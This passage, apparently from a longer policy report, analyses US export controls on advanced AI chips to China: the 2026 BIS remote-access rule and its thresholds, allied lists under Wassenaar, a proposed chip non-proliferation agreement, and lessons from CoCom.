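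The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that freedom. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any destination if it knows a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts providing a significant volume of computing power to such companies after receiving the chips.

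"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H200s (at 15,830 each) or 333 B200s. DeepSeek's reported cluster of 2,048 H800s totaled 32.4 million, nearly three times the limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, or roughly two months on that cluster. At the same efficiency, 758 H200s would take about five months. The limit therefore slows training on that scale without preventing it, and it matters more for larger models.

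The limit restricts how much computing power a data centre provides, so using weaker chips does not avoid it if the customer rents more of them. An operator could instead divide the chips among several buildings, so the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 500 H200s each for Chinese customers would exceed the limit if linked, but not if separate. A Chinese customer could therefore rent from several unconnected sites, though training one large model across them would be harder.

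According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies to chips in 3A090.a and .b, computers containing them and related items. An exporter therefore does not need a licence under this provision to supply a data centre with chips below the 3A090 limits. Such chips might still count towards the total at a site that also has controlled ones. If they do, about 5,070 chips with the H20's performance would use up the whole allowance. If they do not, an operator could provide any number of them alongside 757 H200s. Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the aggregation method before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

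The rule makes one exception based on purpose, for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat, but the same chips can train language models, so the exemption depends on how the customer uses them. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

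BIS also required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

The same rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the foundry presumption for designers that lack approved or authorised status and are located, or have a parent headquartered, in a country for which advanced chips need a licence. Such designers could previously rebut it with attestations from foundries or packaging companies. A chip's transistor count, however, does not show who owns the company that ordered it. Lee Hyung-doo (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reports that BIS sharply reduced the use of the approved packaging route to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries.

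### Sales and legislation in late 2026

US approval for the H200 did not lead to large sales. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had obtained access under US licences but that deliveries were negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China approved imports case by case. Each company's US-licensed allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

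On 17 November, the day after BIS filed the new rule, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. The title of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) indicates that this was Nvidia's own decision. The January rule had not barred these sales. H20 sales had dwindled a year earlier under pressure from Beijing.

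Some members of Congress want to limit the government's discretion by law. In December 2025, senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have required BIS, for 30 months, to deny licences to China for chips above the limits then in force. In mid-November 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentioned a bill still pending in the Senate. BIS can change its own limits much faster than Congress can change a statute. The January rule, for example, took effect the day it was published, without prior public comment.

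## Whether an allied list on the nuclear model would keep up better

The United States meant its chip limits to become a shared list. A commenter on the October 2022 rule pointed out that the new entries were US-only and asked for codes that showed this, such as 3A990 instead of 3A090. BIS refused in October 2023 because it planned to submit the entries to the Wassenaar Arrangement "for adoption as multilateral controls".

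Wassenaar is a group of 42 governments that keeps a common control list for conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Like the NSG, it changes its list only by consensus. Russia belongs to both groups, while China belongs only to the NSG.

The plan had produced no common chip control by early 2025. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, still described the American controls as focusing on items outside the multilateral agreements. It explains that members can usually add items only once a year, and that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out controls directed against any particular state, but this is a limited obstacle because a list entry describes goods and each member decides which buyers to refuse.

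Russia is a bigger obstacle. It has vetoed updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The regimes have still made incremental changes, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes that year's lists as "updated and improved". But Russia has little reason to agree to a limit meant to keep AI chips from China.

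### What the allies have listed

Governments that wanted the blocked controls have adopted them nationally. Hogan Lovells name seven EU states that have done so, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, and note that their lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. In November 2025 the EU added blocked items to its common list as a "500 series", and the United Kingdom plans similar controls, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The Bureau of Industry and Security has its own "900 series" for controls it shares with partner countries but that the regimes have not adopted. These items need a licence worldwide, but an exception covers specified countries that have adopted equivalent controls.

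This approach is known as "Wassenaar minus one", meaning Wassenaar without Russia. In January 2024, US and EU officials discussed whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024).

It is unclear how far these lists cover AI chips. BIS left them in 3A090, under a code meant for multilateral controls. The EU's new series covers some advanced computing chips, but Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) and ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* both give as their example field programmable logic devices, whose circuits the customer configures after purchase, unlike those of Nvidia's processors. Neither mentions a limit like TPP. CSIS found that allies could legally list AI chips on their own authority, but that none had controls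 on advanced chips covering all of China, with the partial exception of Taiwan. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 cover chipmaking equipment. There is therefore no clear evidence that any ally controls AI chips by numbers comparable to those in 3A090.

### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

A shared list only determines which sales governments examine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes adding a condition of supply, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Under this "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to countries that comply with safeguards on training powerful models. A new International AI Agency would help write the safeguards and monitor compliance.

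Members would start with a registry of individual chips, which they could build from the reports of six companies. They would then add random audits and security features built into the chips, such as location checks. They would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme only in the last stage, and a country could regain access by complying.

Belfield argues that chips suit such an agreement better than nuclear goods do. Each good on the NSG's Dual-Use List has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so few governments would have to agree. A new group could also include Taiwan, which belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the NSG.

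The comparison is uneven because the nuclear figures count the makers of a good, while the chip figures count companies at one step of production. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, but Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei all design AI chips. Concentration also doesn't prevent redesign, since one company, Nvidia, produced the A800, the H800 and the H20. It does make it easier for governments to agree on controls and trace shipments, but they would still have to define "state-of-the-art" in a list entry.

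Belfield concedes that the agreement could encourage smuggling and home-grown Chinese chips, divide countries into haves and have-nots, and antagonise China. He mainly replies that the existing controls already give buyers reason to evade them, and that the agreement would at least offer China a route to legal access. He also considered smuggling relatively insignificant, which now looks optimistic. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno cite an investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China after the controls tightened in 2025.

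### Purpose, numbers and names

The drafters of an allied list could use any of the methods in the nuclear lists to write its entry for chips. The table shows how those methods would apply to three chips that Nvidia designed for China.

| Possible entry | A800 | H20 | RTX 4090D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: designed or prepared for AI in data centres | covered | covered | free |
| Numbers: October 2022 limits | free | free | free |
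| Numbers: October 2023 limits | covered | free | free |
| Numbers: memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more | covered | covered | free |
| Names: A100 and H100 | free | free | free |

An entry that defines chips by purpose covers both data-centre chips, because slowing a chip's links or arithmetic does not change its purpose. BIS has defended this kind of wording. One commenter asked BIS to replace "specially designed" in the 2022 entries with technical parameters, citing a 1951 principle of CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export control regime. BIS answered that it needed the term to define the scope of the controls.

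AI chips are harder to control by purpose than centrifuge rotors. A rotor has few uses besides enriching uranium, but a data-centre AI chip can serve an online shop or an army. BIS wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and military technology, had made it much harder to identify purely civil sales. A defender of purpose entries can reply that an entry only has to bring the sale to an official, who then judges the buyer, as happens with the Trigger List. However, nuclear officials can rely on international inspectors to check how a buyer uses the material, and no comparable body checks what a data centre computes.

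An entry based only on purpose would also cover old and weak AI chips, which would mean many more licence applications. The NSG's rotor entry combines purpose with physical limits, and a chip entry could similarly combine data-centre purpose with a low TPP floor. Designers could still make chips that fall below the floor, but these would be less powerful, and the floor could be low without affecting gaming cards. The weakness would be relying on the manufacturer's description of the product, as with the RTX 4090D.

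Numerical thresholds are easier to apply consistently, which matters more when several governments enforce the same list. An exporter in Japan and a customs officer in the Netherlands can work out the same TPP from the same data sheet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about limits on AI training. It favors a count of operations because measures of memory and interconnect speed, though useful, are too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. It also proposes that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. A simple measure can miss other strengths, however, such as the fast memory of the H20, which has a low TPP.

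Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that thresholds are "always imperfect, but still feasible". They cite the October 2023 revision, which they say covered the relevant chips, so that widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention. The H20 is a counterexample, because Nvidia designed it to fit the revised limits and legally sold billions of dollars' worth.

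A weaker version of the argument holds up. Unlike the A800 and H800, the H20 had only a fraction of the original chip's processing performance. Some buyers kept paying smugglers for banned chips, which suggests they did not regard the H20 as an equal substitute. The 2023 limits therefore made the redesigned chip much less useful to customers who wanted to train models, but did much less to restrict those who wanted to run them. Aarne and Petrie also expect governments to renegotiate thresholds continuously, so their case depends on how fast governments can agree.

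A list of product names requires no calculation. The closest argument for such a list in the 2023 comments was for naming buyers. A Chinese computer centre could quietly upgrade past the limit that defines a supercomputer, so a commenter asked BIS to publish the names of known sites to make compliance more consistent and less burdensome. BIS agreed to keep naming organisations but also kept the general test.

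Listing companies by name has shown why a general test is necessary. Huawei sold its Honor business in 2020, and Honor then escaped the controls because BIS did not list it, according to Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission. Product names are just as easy to change, so they work better as examples attached to a broader definition, as in BIS's 2025 guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips.

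### Speed and reach

BIS took 11 months to publish a rule in response to the A800. Eighteen months later, it restricted the H20. Gregory Allen of CSIS, whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, calls companies' appetite for legal loopholes "infinite" and says the government has shown it can manage "one update per year".

Wassenaar's three-year delay would be much worse. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the performance of the best data-centre chip would more than quadruple in that time. A fixed limit would become stricter relative to new products, but a loophole in its wording would stay open for the whole period. Delay does less harm to the NSG's list because the steel strength a centrifuge needs changes slowly.

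Buyers also get advance warning when governments negotiate controls. The Netherlands and Japan announced their equipment controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from those two countries, in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites. BIS can avoid giving this warning by publishing a rule without first proposing it. It wrote that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

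Reaching agreement with allies causes delay, but it can reduce the number of alternative suppliers. Rogowsky points out that Chinese companies can turn to European or Asian firms if allies don't adopt similar controls. This matters more for equipment and memory than for finished AI chips, because American companies design most of the leading chips and US rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. An allied list wouldn't bind Huawei, their main competitor in China, but allies can restrict the machines and memory it needs. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot substantially slow China without the allies that produce that equipment and memory.

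However, governments that share a list may not enforce it the same way. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate in 2023 that the Dutch and Japanese controls, unlike the American rules, would not stop those countries' own citizens from helping advanced chip factories in China. Japan also did not plan to review licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to a Reuters report cited by CSIS. Washington has been inconsistent too, changing its policy on the H20 and H200 without changing 3A090. A common list would not have prevented that if each government still decided its own licences. Park writes that disagreements in Washington over the H20 have cast doubt on the credibility of the American effort, which makes it harder to keep allies' support.

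Rogowsky proposes a "Tech Control Alliance" with common lists, shared licensing data and a standing framework to update controls "in real-time". The alliance could update controls quickly across its member countries, but only if members gave up the right to block one another's updates or reliably agreed within months. The American 900 series avoids the veto by letting each government act separately and rewarding those that adopt equivalent controls. However, governments may word their controls differently or adopt none at all.

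### The record of CoCom

CoCom is the closest precedent for an allied list that excludes the rival. From 1949 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. They disbanded CoCom in 1994. Its atomic energy list passed to the NSG, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and Wassenaar succeeded CoCom as the regime for conventional arms and other dual-use goods.

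Allied governments found it hard to keep CoCom's controls narrow. Lind and Mastanduno recount that the United States pressed its partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on keeping these controls even though, as *The Economist* noted, anybody could buy the machines "at a thousand different places". Members could also ask for exceptions, which ran into the thousands each year in the 1970s.

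Some allies broke the rules. French firms sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, and the French government excused the sales partly by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the numerical limits. Japan's Toshiba had refused similar orders but changed its mind when it learned of the French sales. Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg together supplied machines that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers.

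CoCom may still have delayed Soviet advances. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet acquisition of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because the Soviet lag had other causes, especially the economy's difficulty in absorbing the technology it did obtain.

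Lind and Mastanduno expect cooperation to be harder now, because China threatens America's allies less directly than the Soviet Union did and trades with them far more. Chinese companies are also much better at building on foreign technology than Soviet ones were. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the semiconductor industry offers unusually good conditions for controls, but predict that allies will become less willing to enforce them as the list grows. The American controls have already expanded to memory and rented computing.
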